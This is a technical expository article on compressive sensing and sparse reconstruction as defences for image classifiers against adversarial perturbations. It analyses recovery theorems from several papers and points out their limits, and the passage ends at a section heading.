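# Compressive sensing and blockwise reconstruction as a defence for image classifiers

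## What compressive sensing is and how it is used as a defence

Compressive sensing, or compressed sensing, is a signal-processing technique for recovering a signal from fewer linear measurements than the signal has entries. It works for sparse signals, meaning those with only a few nonzero coefficients in some known basis. Mathematicians worked out the theory in the mid-2000s with cameras, medical scanners and radars in mind, where extra measurements are hard to obtain. Since about 2018, researchers have also tried using it to protect image classifiers, the programs (today mostly neural networks) that assign labels to pictures, against pictures altered to fool them. The defender takes an incomplete set of measurements of the picture, computes a new picture from them on the assumption that natural images are sparse, and gives the new picture to the classifier. This process is meant to remove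 the alteration.

### Adversarial perturbations and their budgets

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier misclassify it. If an image is a list $x$ of pixel values, the attacker adds a list $e$, and the classifier receives $x+e$. In *Robust width*, Peck and Goossens (2024) show a photograph of ice cream that a standard network labels "burrito" after a change too faint to notice.

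"Small" needs a measure. Dhaliwal and Hambrook (2019), in *Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise*, treat the three that matter here. Each comes with a perturbation budget, the largest value the attacker may reach. For an image of four pixels:

- The $\ell_0$ norm counts the changed pixels. The perturbation $(0,0,200,0)$ has $\ell_0$ norm 1 and fits a budget of one pixel, however violent the change to that pixel. Stickers on a road sign are roughly of this kind.
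- The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length. For $(3,0,-4,0)$ it is $\sqrt{9+16}=5$.
- The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. For $(2,-2,2,-2)$ it is 2, although every pixel has moved and the $\ell_2$ norm is 4. Budgets in this norm usually appear as fractions such as 4/255, which means four steps on a scale of pixel values from 0 to 255.

### Recovering an image from too few measurements

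Let the image $x$ have $N$ pixels. A measurement matrix $\Phi$ with $M$ rows and $N$ columns, where $M<N$, turns it into $M$ measurements:

$$y = \Phi x.$$

Each entry of $y$ is a weighted sum of the pixels. *Compressive Sensing* (Baraniuk, 2007) describes a camera that measures such sums with a single light sensor. An array of tiny mirrors sends the light from a random selection of pixels to the sensor, which records the total. The mirrors then switch to another random pattern. From 1,600 such readings, the camera produced a recognisable 4,096-pixel picture of a ball.

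Recovering $x$ requires extra knowledge about it, because $M$ equations cannot determine $N$ unknowns. If $r$ is any vector with $\Phi r = 0$, then $x$ and $x+r$ produce the same measurements, and there are infinitely many such vectors. Write the image as $x=\Psi s$, where the columns of $\Psi$ form a basis and $s$ lists the coefficients. In a Fourier or cosine basis, the columns are waves of different frequencies; in a wavelet basis, they are short ripples, each confined to one part of the picture. The image is $K$-sparse if at most $K$ entries of $s$ are non-zero, and approximately sparse if a few entries are large and the rest small. Photographs are approximately sparse. Candès and Wakin (2008), in *An Introduction To Compressive Sampling*, took a picture of a million pixels and set all but its 25,000 largest wavelet coefficients to zero. The result was hardly distinguishable from the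 original, and 96,000 suitable measurements were enough to recover the simplified picture exactly.

The reason sparsity helps takes only a few lines. Put $\Theta=\Phi\Psi$, so that $y=\Theta s$, and suppose that two different $K$-sparse vectors fit the same measurements. Their difference has at most $2K$ non-zero entries, and $\Theta$ sends it to zero. So if $\Theta$ sends no $2K$-sparse vector to zero (apart from zero itself), only one $K$-sparse solution can exist. The restricted isometry property is the quantitative form of this condition. For sparsity level $S$ it asks for a constant $\delta_S$, not too close to 1, such that

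$$(1-\delta_S)\,\|v\|_2^2 \;\le\; \|\Theta v\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta_S)\,\|v\|_2^2 \qquad \text{for every } S\text{-sparse } v.$$

In words, the matrix nearly preserves the length of every sparse vector. Two sparse images that differ noticeably therefore have noticeably different measurements, and a little measurement noise cannot cause one to be mistaken for the other. Checking this property directly requires testing every possible choice of non-zero positions, which is infeasible at realistic sizes, so random matrices are usually used instead. Baraniuk explains that a matrix of random Gaussian entries has the property with high probability when $M\ge cK\log(N/K)$, for a small constant $c$.

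That leaves the job of finding the sparse solution. Trying every set of positions is again out of the question. Basis pursuit replaces the count of non-zero entries with the sum of their absolute values:

$$\min_{s}\ \|s\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Theta s=y.$$

This is a linear program, which standard software solves. When the measurements are noisy, the constraint loosens to $\|\Theta s-y\|_2\le\varepsilon$.

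A case with two measurements and three unknowns is small enough to do by hand. Take

$$\Theta=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad y=\begin{pmatrix}3\\3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every solution has the form $(3-t,\;3-t,\;t)$. The sum of absolute values is $2|3-t|+|t|$, which falls from 6 at $t=0$ to 3 at $t=3$ and then rises. Basis pursuit therefore returns $(0,0,3)$, the only solution with a single non-zero entry. Minimising the $\ell_2$ norm, the classical approach, gives $t=2$ and the vector $(1,1,2)$, which is not sparse. Basis pursuit fails if the true vector is $(3,3,0)$, because the measurements are the same and it still returns $(0,0,3)$. When the sparsity assumption is wrong, the reconstruction is also wrong, and the error cannot be detected from the measurements.

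Iterative thresholding is the common alternative to a linear program. It starts from $s=0$ and repeats

$$s \leftarrow T\!\left(s+\Theta^{\top}(y-\Theta s)\right).$$

The difference $y-\Theta s$ is the part of the measurements that the current estimate does not account for. The step converts this difference back into coefficients, adds them to the estimate, and applies $T$ to make the result sparse again. Hard thresholding keeps the $K$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. With $K=1$, the vector $(6,-1,3)$ becomes $(6,0,0)$. Soft thresholding moves every entry towards zero by a fixed amount $\lambda$, stopping at zero. With $\lambda=2$, the same vector becomes $(4,0,1)$.

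### The defence and its three designs

As a defence the procedure runs as follows. The attacker supplies $x+e$. The defender computes

$$y=\Phi(x+e)=\Phi x+\Phi e,$$

so the perturbation enters the recovery problem as noise in the measurements. A recovery algorithm then produces the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and the classifier labels $\hat{x}$ instead of the image that arrived. The defence succeeds if $\hat{x}$ lies close enough to $x$ for the label to be right, and recovery theorems bound that distance under stated conditions. In its pure form the scheme leaves the classifier unchanged, so a defender can put it in front of a network that somebody else trained.

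Papers in this literature use the term "compressive sensing" for quite different designs, and evidence about one design does not necessarily apply to another.

The design closest to textbook compressive sensing undersamples the image. Peck and Goossens compute the Fourier transform of the incoming picture, keep each coefficient with a fixed probability and discard the rest. They then fill in the missing coefficients by repeated soft thresholding in a second transform, such as wavelets, and pass the result to an ordinary pre-trained classifier. None of these steps requires training. Their theory rests on a condition they call robust width, which is weaker than the restricted isometry property and also covers images that are only approximately sparse. The defender already has the full image, so the purpose of undersampling is to force the final image to be sparse rather than to save measurements.

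Ordinary compression such as JPEG also discards information, but what it keeps depends on the picture. JPEG applies a cosine transform and, roughly speaking, keeps the large coefficients, so an attacker can get a coefficient preserved by making it large. The undersampling design instead selects coefficients at random, independently of the picture, and uses optimisation to fill in the missing ones.

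A second design keeps every pixel. Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018), in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, consider an attacker with an $\ell_0$ budget, who corrupts at most $t$ pixels by any amount. The received image is then the sum of two unknowns that are sparse in different senses, an image with $k$ large cosine coefficients $\hat{s}$ and an error $e$ with $t$ non-zero pixels:

$$y=\Psi \hat{s}+e=\begin{pmatrix}\Psi & I\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\hat{s}\\ e\end{pmatrix}.$$

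With $n$ pixels there are $n$ equations and $2n$ unknowns, so there are too few equations, as in compressive sensing, even though the defender has discarded no pixels. The idea comes from *Decoding by Linear Programming* (Candes and Tao, 2004), which showed how to recover a message exactly when an unknown but limited set of its encoded entries is corrupt. Dhaliwal and Hambrook derive a restricted isometry constant of $\sqrt{ckt/n}$ for the combined matrix, where $c$ depends on how evenly the basis elements spread over the pixels. The restricted isometry property is therefore meaningful only when $kt$ is well below $n$.

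Four pixels are enough to see the method work and to see where it departs from JPEG. Take a uniform grey picture $(2,2,2,2)$, which has one non-zero cosine coefficient, and let the attacker add 8 to the last pixel, so that the defender receives $(2,2,2,10)$. Keeping only the largest cosine coefficient, as a JPEG-like compressor would, gives $(4,4,4,4)$: the corrupted pixel has contaminated the whole picture. The algorithm of Bafna and colleagues instead holds two estimates, one of the image and one of the error, and updates each by hard thresholding after subtracting the other's previous value. Starting from zero for both, the estimates develop like this:

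| Round | Image estimate (every pixel) | Error estimate (last pixel) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 7.5 |

The estimates approach the true values, 2 and 8. Recovery depends on how many pixels are corrupted and hardly at all on how much each one changes. Bafna and colleagues depart from the pure scheme by training the classifier on images reduced to their $k$ largest coefficients, because their algorithm recovers only those coefficients.

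Dhaliwal and Hambrook extend the framework, under the name Compressive Recovery Defense, to perturbations bounded in the $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ norm. These perturbations can change every pixel, so they drop the separate sparse error. For the $\ell_2$ case, they solve basis pursuit with the full, square transform matrix. Nothing is undersampled, and the solution amounts to a single soft thresholding of the image's coefficients. This is a classical denoising step, which raises the question of how much compressive sensing remains in the method. The same question arises for the "sparsifying front end" in *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018), which keeps the $K$ largest wavelet coefficients, sets the others to zero and passes the result to a retrained network. The paper itself lists JPEG compression as a related method.

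The remaining design replaces the fixed basis and the recovery algorithm with a network trained on example images. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Non-iterative Reconstruction of Compressively Sensed Images* (2017) provides the model for this, though it is not about defence. It trains a network to reproduce its input, with the encoder restricted to a single linear layer. After training, that layer's weights are the measurement matrix, and the remaining layers reconstruct the image. *ComDefend* (2018) puts a trained compression model in front of a classifier and runs it patch by patch to save time. Block compressive sensing also divides the image, which leaves seams between the blocks. *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes an intermediate form, in which the encoder expresses the image in a learned dictionary with more elements than strictly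 necessary and then applies hard thresholding. All of these learn their transform from data, whereas JPEG applies the same cosine waves to every image. The recovery theorems apply only if the encoder is linear and the images are sparse in a known basis. Otherwise, the only support for the defence is experimental.

### Why it might work, and the low-frequency objection

All these designs rely on images being sparse in the chosen basis and assume that perturbations are not. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum $w^{\top}x$ of the pixels. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget $\epsilon$ does the most damage by shifting every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, which moves the sum by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. With 10,000 pixels, weights of size 1 and $\epsilon=0.01$, each change is negligible, but together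 they shift the sum by 100. Keeping only $K$ of $N$ coefficients removes most of these contributions. If the attacker does not account for the front end, the shift falls to roughly $K/N$ of its original size, averaged over random classifiers, so keeping 2% of the coefficients reduces a shift of 100 to about 2.

A looser version of the argument relies on frequency. Photographs have most of their energy in low frequencies, which represent smooth, gradual variation, and perturbations are supposed to have most of theirs in high frequencies. This describes common attacks fairly well. *MANI-Pure* (2025) finds that perturbations concentrate in high frequencies, though their spectra differ considerably from one attack to another. *FMVP* (2026), which studies video classifiers, reports a surge of high-frequency energy under projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly follows the gradient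 of the classifier's error. But it finds hardly any trace in the spectrum from an attack that searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) confirms that attacks on a normally trained network concentrate in the high frequencies, but it also shows that the same network is fragile at practically every frequency, except perhaps the very lowest. Removing the high frequencies therefore does not make the network robust.

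*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) describes an attack that perturbs only the lowest eighth of the cosine frequencies in each direction, which leaves 2,352 adjustable numbers out of 150,528. The white-box version succeeded on every image. Its mean squared change was about two and a half times that of the unrestricted attack, but the perturbations remained imperceptible. The success rate was 95.5% with the lowest sixteenth of the frequencies in each direction and 56% with the lowest thirty-second. Restricting black-box attacks to low frequencies also got them past JPEG compression.

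Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested whether low-frequency perturbations work because of their frequency or only because they reduce the search space. They confined perturbations to low, middle, high or randomly chosen cosine frequencies and tried them on the four best defences from a 2017 competition, each of which processes the image before an adversarially trained network labels it. The low-frequency perturbations were consistently the most effective. Against them, the winning entry, a trained denoiser, gave no more protection than no denoiser. However, the low-frequency changes were visible at the competition's budget of 16/255, they had no advantage on the tiny images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, and none of the four defences used compressive sensing.

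For compressive sensing, though, the difficulty follows from the definitions alone. Suppose the attacker brightens the grey picture from before by 1 everywhere, to $(3,3,3,3)$. The altered picture is exactly as sparse as the original, so a perfect sparse recovery returns it with the perturbation intact. In general, no method that relies on sparsity alone can remove a perturbation built from the basis elements that the image already uses. The attacker must still stay within the budget and fool the classifier with changes of this kind, and Guo and colleagues' experiments suggest that ordinary classifiers can be fooled this way.

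Gupta, Chattopadhyay and Yadav (2021), in *Compressive Sensing Based Adaptive Defence Against Adversarial Images*, raise the objection against earlier compressive sensing defences, including that of Bafna and colleagues. It is not quite fair to Bafna and colleagues, whose theorem assumes that few pixels are corrupted but makes no assumption about frequency, since a single corrupted pixel has energy at all frequencies. To address the objection, Gupta and colleagues model the attack as an addition to the Fourier coefficients and choose among several recovery algorithms as evidence about the attack accumulates. This does not solve the problem of the brightened picture, because brightening alters a coefficient needed to reconstruct the image.

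Researchers still disagree about how adversarial examples relate to frequency. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) concludes that they are neither a high-frequency nor a low-frequency phenomenon, and *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) still describes the findings as contradictory. Peck and Goossens accept the criticism and infer that removing a fixed band of frequencies cannot be enough. Their random mask avoids this mistake, but the argument about shared basis elements still applies to it.

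### Static, adaptive, white-box and black-box tests

Whether this defence protects a classifier in practice depends on the attack. Clean accuracy is the share of images the system labels correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under a stated attack. Robust accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used.

In a static attack, the tester computes the perturbation against the undefended classifier and then feeds the perturbed image through the defended system. In an adaptive attack, the tester designs the perturbation with knowledge of the defence and computes it through the defence, so that it survives measurement and reconstruction. Tests also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box test, the attacker has the full model, including its weights. In a black-box test, the attacker can only submit images and see the model's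 outputs, or else attacks a substitute model and hopes that the result transfers.

Papers use these terms differently. An attack that is "white-box" in the sense of full access to the classifier can still be static if the attacker ignores the defence when computing the attack. Sharma and colleagues call this case "grey-box", while Gopalakrishnan and colleagues call it "semi-white box" and keep "white box" for an attacker who also knows the front end. "Adaptive" in the title of Gupta and colleagues' paper describes the defence, not the attack.

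The distinction matters because reconstruction is hard to attack for reasons unrelated to robustness. Most strong attacks follow the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the pixels. Hard thresholding makes abrupt selections, and a random mask changes the gradient from one run to the next. An attack may then fail because its gradients are missing, noisy or wrong, even though images that fool the system exist. This is called gradient masking, and Peck and Goossens note that it has often made the robustness gained from JPEG compression and similar transformations illusory. Bafna and colleagues thought it unclear how anyone would reverse-engineer their algorithm, since it is non-differentiable, and they tested it with attacks that were not designed to break it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) later included their defence among its targets.

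## What the recovery theorems guarantee against an attacker

Compressive sensing was developed for settings where the measurements are the only data available. A scanner with too few readings has no picture until an algorithm computes one, so a theorem that limits the error to a few times the measurement noise is useful. Cahill and Mixon (2014), in an earlier paper also titled *Robust width*, cite a standard result that, for a matrix with restricted isometry constant 0.2, the reconstruction of a sparse signal differs from the true signal by at most 8.5 times the noise.

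The defender already has the attacked picture, which differs from the original by no more than the perturbation budget. A recovery theorem helps only if it guarantees a better result than leaving that picture unchanged, so each theorem below needs that comparison.

### A linear classifier behind a sparsifying front end

Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues analyse the sparsifying front end described earlier, which keeps $K$ of $N$ coefficients, followed by a linear classifier $w^{\top}x$ (*Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, 2018). They bound how far the attack moves the classifier's output, which is closer to what a defender cares about than the distance between two images.

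Suppose that the picture is exactly $K$-sparse in an orthonormal basis, and that the perturbation $e$ does not change which $K$ coefficients are the largest. The front end then returns $x+Pe$, where $P$ is the projection onto the $K$ basis elements that the picture uses. The rest of $e$ disappears, and the output moves by

$$w^{\top}Pe=(Pw)^{\top}e.$$

An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget $\epsilon$ who ignores the front end chooses $e=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w)$, while one who knows about it chooses $e=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(Pw)$ and moves the output by $\epsilon\|Pw\|_1$.

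Marzi and colleagues then treat the weights as independent random numbers with mean and median zero. This gives the factor of roughly $K/N$ mentioned earlier for an attacker who ignores the front end. If the attacker knows about the front end, the factor is, with high probability, at most of order $K/N$ times a power of $\log N$. This second bound assumes that the weights are bounded and the basis elements are localised, meaning that the absolute values of each element's entries sum to at most about $\log N$.

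In the earlier example, keeping 200 of 10,000 coefficients reduced a shift of 100 to about 2. An attacker who knows about the front end can cause a larger shift, and how much larger depends on how localised the basis elements are. If the 200 elements are simple wavelets, each covering a separate patch of 16 pixels, the average shift is about 6. For any orthonormal basis, the inequality $\|Pw\|_1\le\sqrt{N}\,\|Pw\|_2$ limits the average shift to about 14. Cosine waves, which extend over the whole picture, come fairly close to that limit, at about 11. The front end therefore still helps against an informed attacker, but the shift that remains is much larger than the fraction $K/N$ of the original.

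Two of the assumptions are questionable. The first is that the perturbation does not change which coefficients are selected. Marzi and colleagues prove that this holds if every retained coefficient exceeds $2M\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget and $M$ is the largest sum of absolute values in any basis element. Their tests use 28×28 pictures with pixel values from −1 to 1, a budget of 0.25 and about 16 retained coefficients. In a cosine basis $M$ would be 28, so each retained coefficient would have to exceed 14. But the squared coefficients of such a picture add up to at most 784, so at most three can exceed 14. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the selection may stay the same even when the condition fails. Marzi and colleagues also report that the condition approximately held for the wavelets they used.

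The assumption of random weights is the bigger problem. If $w$ is a combination of the $K$ basis elements that the picture uses, then $Pw=w$ and the front end does not reduce the attack's effect, even when the attacker ignores the front end. Trained weights tend toward this case. The classifier in these tests is a support vector machine, whose weight vector is a weighted sum of training images and so contains only basis elements found in those images. Different images use different elements, so a real classifier falls somewhere between the random case and the case with no protection, but the theorem does not establish where.

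Gopalakrishnan and colleagues extend the reasoning to neural networks. Many networks consist of linear operations and switches, such as units that output zero for negative inputs. As long as no switch flips, the difference between two class scores is a linear function of the picture, and the analysis applies to its weights. This gives a method for constructing attacks and an intuition for the defence, but no theorem about whole networks, because a perturbation can flip switches.

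### Corrupting a few pixels

The strongest guarantee concerns an attacker with an $\ell_0$ budget, who can change at most $t$ of the $n$ pixels. It rests on the uncertainty principle that a picture made of few waves cannot be concentrated in few pixels. Suppose the matrix $F$ that turns coefficients into pixels has entries satisfying $|F_{ij}|^2\le c/n$, where $c=1$ for the Fourier matrix. If a picture has $k$ non-zero coefficients, then any $t$ of its pixels hold at most a fraction $\sqrt{ckt/n}$ of its $\ell_2$ length. When this fraction is small, the image differs enough from the attacker's error for an algorithm to separate them.

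When the fraction reaches 1, separation can become impossible. An example is a black 28×28 picture with a white vertical line one pixel wide. The line occupies 28 pixels, and because it is constant from top to bottom, its two-dimensional Fourier transform has only 28 non-zero coefficients. Here $kt=28\times28=n$, and a defender cannot tell whether the line was in the original picture or an attacker drew it on a black one. Splitting the line's pixels and its coefficients into halves gives a collision at $kt=n/4$, where two different images with 14 coefficients each become identical after 14 pixels of each are changed.

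The white-line example also shows why a correction by Dhaliwal and Hambrook matters. As printed, the main theorem of Bafna and colleagues bounds the recovery error for any $t$-sparse corruption, and the bound is zero for an exactly sparse image. This would imply exact recovery for the white line, where the defender can only guess. Dhaliwal and Hambrook point out that the theorem lacks the hypothesis $t=O(n/k)$. The proof depends on a lemma that includes this hypothesis, which was apparently left out of the theorem by accident.

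Their own Theorem 1 comes with explicit constants. Write $s$ for the image's coefficients, $s_k$ for the same vector with all but the $k$ largest set to zero, and $s^{(T)}$ for the estimate after $T$ rounds of iterative hard thresholding. Define

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{27\,ckt}{n}},\qquad C=\frac{\sqrt{3}\,\sqrt{1+2\sqrt{ckt/n}}}{1-r}.$$

If $r<1$, then

$$\|s^{(T)}-s_k\|_2\;\le\; r^{T}\sqrt{\|s_k\|_2^2+\|e\|_2^2}\;+\;C\,\|s-s_k\|_2 .$$

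The perturbation appears only in the first term, which shrinks by the factor $r$ in every round. With $n=784$, $k=5$ and $t=1$, $r$ is about 0.41, so 16 rounds reduce a corruption of length 1,000 to less than 0.001. The second term is $C$ times the length of the coefficients outside the top $k$, so it vanishes for exactly sparse images but not for approximately sparse ones. An attacker gains nothing by making the changed pixels more extreme, whereas the bounds for $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks grow with the size of the perturbation.

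The price is the condition $r<1$, which for the Fourier matrix means $kt<n/27$. (The 27 arises because the proof needs the restricted isometry property for vectors three times less sparse, in both the image and the error.) Dhaliwal and Hambrook also give a version that needs only $kt<n/8$. Its bound contains the additional term $\|e\|_2$, multiplied by a constant that is always greater than 2. It therefore grows with the perturbation and never beats the unprotected picture, which lies at distance $\|e\|_2$ from the original. The following numbers of corrupted pixels are the most that each version covers:

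| Picture | Coefficients $k$ | $t$ with $kt<n/27$ | $t$ with $kt<n/8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28×28 | 5 | 5 | 19 |
| 28×28 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 28×28 | 40 | 0 | 2 |
| 224×224 | 100 | 18 | 62 |
| 224×224 | 1,000 | 1 | 6 |

These limits are small. In their tests on handwritten digits, Bafna and colleagues kept 40 coefficients and let the attacker change up to 55 pixels, so $kt$ reached 2,200 in pictures with 784 pixels, far above these limits. They also used the cosine transform, for which $c$ is close to 4 in two dimensions, and this divides every limit on $kt$ by about four. If a fixed share $p$ of the coefficients matters, larger pictures don't raise the limit on $t$, because $k=pn$ and the condition becomes $t<1/(27p)$. When $p$ is 2%, the guarantee covers only one changed pixel.

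Even within the permitted range, the constant $C$ can be large. For 28×28 pictures and $k=5$, it is about 3.2 with one corrupted pixel and 28 with five. Basis pursuit extends the range for some combinations of coefficients and corrupted pixels. A second theorem by Dhaliwal and Hambrook covers, for example, 11 coefficients and 11 corrupted pixels in a 28×28 picture, but the error may reach 260 times the length of the discarded coefficients.

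Bafna and colleagues state a sharper bound, in which the discarded coefficients enter with a factor of order $\sqrt{kt/n}$, so their influence shrinks as the image grows. However, their proof has a gap. They show that the coefficients are close to the true ones just before the last thresholding, then infer that the two vectors stay close when only the $k$ largest entries of each are kept. This fails when entries are nearly tied. With $k=1$, the vectors $(1,\,0.99)$ and $(0.99,\,1)$ differ by only 0.01 in each entry, but thresholding turns them into $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Theorem 1 of Dhaliwal and Hambrook does not use this step.

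For large photographs, Bafna and colleagues suggest correcting the picture block by block, since small blocks are often sparse even when the whole picture is not. This works if the corrupted pixels are well spread over the blocks. In an 8×8-pixel block, $n/27$ is about 2.4, so the theorem covers two coefficients and one corrupted pixel. If an attacker puts all the changes into a few blocks, the theorem no longer covers those blocks.

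However, the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The four-pixel example in the previous section had $k=t=1$ and $n=4$, so $kt$ was about seven times the permitted $n/27$, yet the estimates still converged. The white line example shows that no theorem can extend a general guarantee of exact recovery to $kt=n/4$ for this picture size.

### Small changes to every pixel

Most attacks in the literature change every pixel slightly, and the guarantees against them are much weaker. For a perturbation with $\|e\|_2\le\eta$ and an image with exactly $k$ non-zero coefficients, Dhaliwal and Hambrook prove that basis pursuit with the full transform matrix returns coefficients within $6\eta$ of the true ones. The transform preserves lengths, so the reconstructed picture also lies within $6\eta$ of the original, which is a looser bound than the $\eta$ that already holds for the attacked picture.

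The factor of 6 is an artefact of the proof, which uses a tool designed for undersampled measurements, although the image here is fully sampled. Basis pursuit returns an image within $\eta$ of the received one, which is itself within $\eta$ of the original. By the triangle inequality, the reconstruction is therefore within $2\eta$ of the original, without any assumption about sparsity.

That is still twice the error with no defence, and this time the doubling can actually happen. Suppose the picture is again the grey $(2,2,2,2)$, and the attacker darkens every pixel by 0.5, which uses the full budget of $\eta=1$. The defender receives $(1.5,1.5,1.5,1.5)$. Basis pursuit chooses the smallest coefficients compatible with the budget, so it darkens every pixel by another 0.5 and returns $(1,1,1,1)$. The distance from the original is now 2, compared with 1 if there had been no defence.

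For $\ell_\infty$ budgets the outcome depends on how the attacker distributes the perturbation over frequencies. Dhaliwal and Hambrook use a relative of basis pursuit called the Dantzig selector, which limits each coefficient of the residual separately. Let $\eta_1$ be the largest change to any pixel and $\eta_2$ the largest coefficient of the perturbation. For an exactly $k$-sparse image, the error is at most

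$$6\sqrt{k}\,\eta_2 .$$

The attacker's budget fixes $\eta_1$ but leaves $\eta_2$ open. A perturbation that uses the full budget at each of $n$ pixels has length $\sqrt{n}\,\eta_1$. If this length spreads perfectly evenly over the $n$ frequencies, $\eta_2$ equals $\eta_1$. If it all goes into one frequency, as when the attacker brightens the whole picture, $\eta_2$ equals $\sqrt{n}\,\eta_1$. For a 224×224 picture with 1,000 non-zero coefficients the bound comes out as follows:

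| Perturbation | $\eta_2$ | Error with no defence | Bound $6\sqrt{k}\,\eta_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all frequencies | $\eta_1$ | $224\,\eta_1$ | $190\,\eta_1$ |
| Concentrated in one frequency | $224\,\eta_1$ | $224\,\eta_1$ | $42{,}500\,\eta_1$ |

Only the first row gives a bound below the undefended error, and it describes an ideal case. If the attacker picks the sign of each pixel's change at random, the largest coefficient is more than four times $\eta_1$, and the bound is more than three times the undefended error.

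To guard against concentrated perturbations, Dhaliwal and Hambrook required that no pixel of the reconstruction differ from the received picture by more than $\eta_1$. Each pixel then lies within $2\eta_1$ of the original, which caps the error in the second row at $448\,\eta_1$. Like the $2\eta$ above, this is twice the error with no defence. The defender also has to choose $\eta_2$ before seeing the attack. If the value is small, an attacker can violate the theorem's hypothesis by concentrating the perturbation, but a value large enough for every attack makes the limit on the coefficients nearly useless. Bafna and colleagues had remarked that no algorithm can solve their recovery problem well for $\ell_\infty$ noise.

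### The robust width theorem

Peck and Goossens start from a different condition on the measurements, which they take from Cahill and Mixon. Let $\|u\|_\sharp$ be a norm that is small for sparse vectors, usually the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients in some basis. A matrix $\Phi$ has the $(\rho,\alpha)$-robust width property if, for every non-zero vector $u$,

$$\|\Phi u\|_2\le\alpha\|u\|_2\quad\text{implies}\quad\|u\|_2<\rho\,\|u\|_\sharp .$$

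A vector with one non-zero coefficient has $\|u\|_\sharp=\|u\|_2$, while one with $N$ equal coefficients has $\|u\|_\sharp=\sqrt{N}\,\|u\|_2$. A small $\rho$ therefore means that the measurements can strongly shrink only vectors that are spread over many coefficients.

Cahill and Mixon prove that this condition is equivalent, up to constants, to stable recovery by the usual minimisation. If the measurement noise has length at most $\varepsilon$ and $\rho\le 1/(4L)$, the reconstruction error is at most

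$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{\alpha}+4\rho\,E,$$

where $E$, which Peck and Goossens call the sparsity defect, is the distance in the norm $\|\cdot\|_\sharp$ from the signal to the nearest sparse one. The number $L$ depends on the notion of sparsity, and for $K$-sparse vectors it is $\sqrt{K}$. The second term is what makes the result attractive for photographs, which are never exactly sparse.

Theorem 4.8 of Peck and Goossens turns this into a statement about labels. Call a classifier $\tau$-robust on a set of images if no perturbation of $\ell_2$ length below $\tau$ changes its answer on any of them. Assume that the rows of $\Phi$ are orthonormal, that $\Phi$ has the robust width property with $\rho\le1/(4L)$, and define

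$$\kappa=\frac{2}{\alpha}+\frac{4\rho}{\varepsilon}\,E_{\max},$$

with $E_{\max}$ the largest sparsity defect in the set. If $\varepsilon\kappa\le\tau$, the defended classifier is $\varepsilon$-robust. The idea is simple: the reconstruction lands within $\varepsilon\kappa$ of the original, and the bare classifier already tolerates errors of that size. If $\tau$ is the exact limit of the bare classifier, the robust radius grows by a factor of at least $1/\kappa$.

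This is a gain only if $\kappa$ is below 1. Even with perfectly sparse images, $\kappa$ equals $2/\alpha$, so $\alpha$ has to exceed 2, as Peck and Goossens acknowledge. But they prove the robust width property for their measurement matrices, random selections of rows from a Fourier matrix, only for $\alpha<1/3$, where $\kappa$ is greater than 6. If the bare classifier withstands every perturbation of length below 1, the theorem guarantees at most that the defended one withstands perturbations of length below one sixth.

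A better choice of matrix cannot bring $\kappa$ down to 2. The paper does not state this result, which is inferred here from the definitions. Because the rows of $\Phi$ are orthonormal, $\|\Phi u\|_2\le\|u\|_2$ for every $u$. If $\alpha$ were 1 or more, every vector would satisfy the left-hand side of the robust width property, so every non-zero vector would have to satisfy $\|u\|_2<\rho\|u\|_\sharp$. For $K$-sparse vectors in an orthonormal basis, a vector $u$ with a single non-zero coefficient, equal to 1, has both norms equal to 1, so $\rho$ would have to exceed 1. But the theorem requires $\rho\le1/(4\sqrt{K})$, which is at most $1/4$. Hence $\alpha$ is always below 1, and $\kappa$ is always above 2.

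Changing the basis or the sparsity norm does not help. Cahill and Mixon's general framework requires that, for every sparse $a$ and every vector $z$, we can write $z=z_1+z_2$ with $\|a+z_1\|_\sharp=\|a\|_\sharp+\|z_1\|_\sharp$ and $\|z_2\|_\sharp\le L\|z\|_2$. Choosing $z=-a$ gives $a+z_1=-z_2$ and therefore $\|a\|_\sharp\le L\|a\|_2$. With $\alpha\ge1$ and $\rho\le1/(4L)$, the robust width property would then give $\|a\|_2<\tfrac14\|a\|_2$, which is impossible for any non-zero $a$. Theorem 4.8 therefore never guarantees an improvement under its hypotheses.

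The theorem and the algorithm also do not quite match. In the theorem, the incoming picture serves as the measurement vector, and the defence applies $\Phi$ to the recovered signal at the end. The published algorithm instead takes incomplete measurements of the incoming picture and returns the recovered signal itself. For the theorem's version, the triangle inequality alone limits the error to $2\varepsilon$, as it did for basis pursuit. The robust width bound is always weaker, because $2/\alpha$ is greater than 2.

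Peck and Goossens leave open whether the factor $2/\alpha$ is the best possible, and conjecture that a better analysis could improve the constant considerably. The argument above allows for such an improvement, but it rules out a certified gain from the theorem as it stands. Their case for the defence therefore rests on its performance under attack, which a later section covers.

### Perturbations that lead from one sparse image to another

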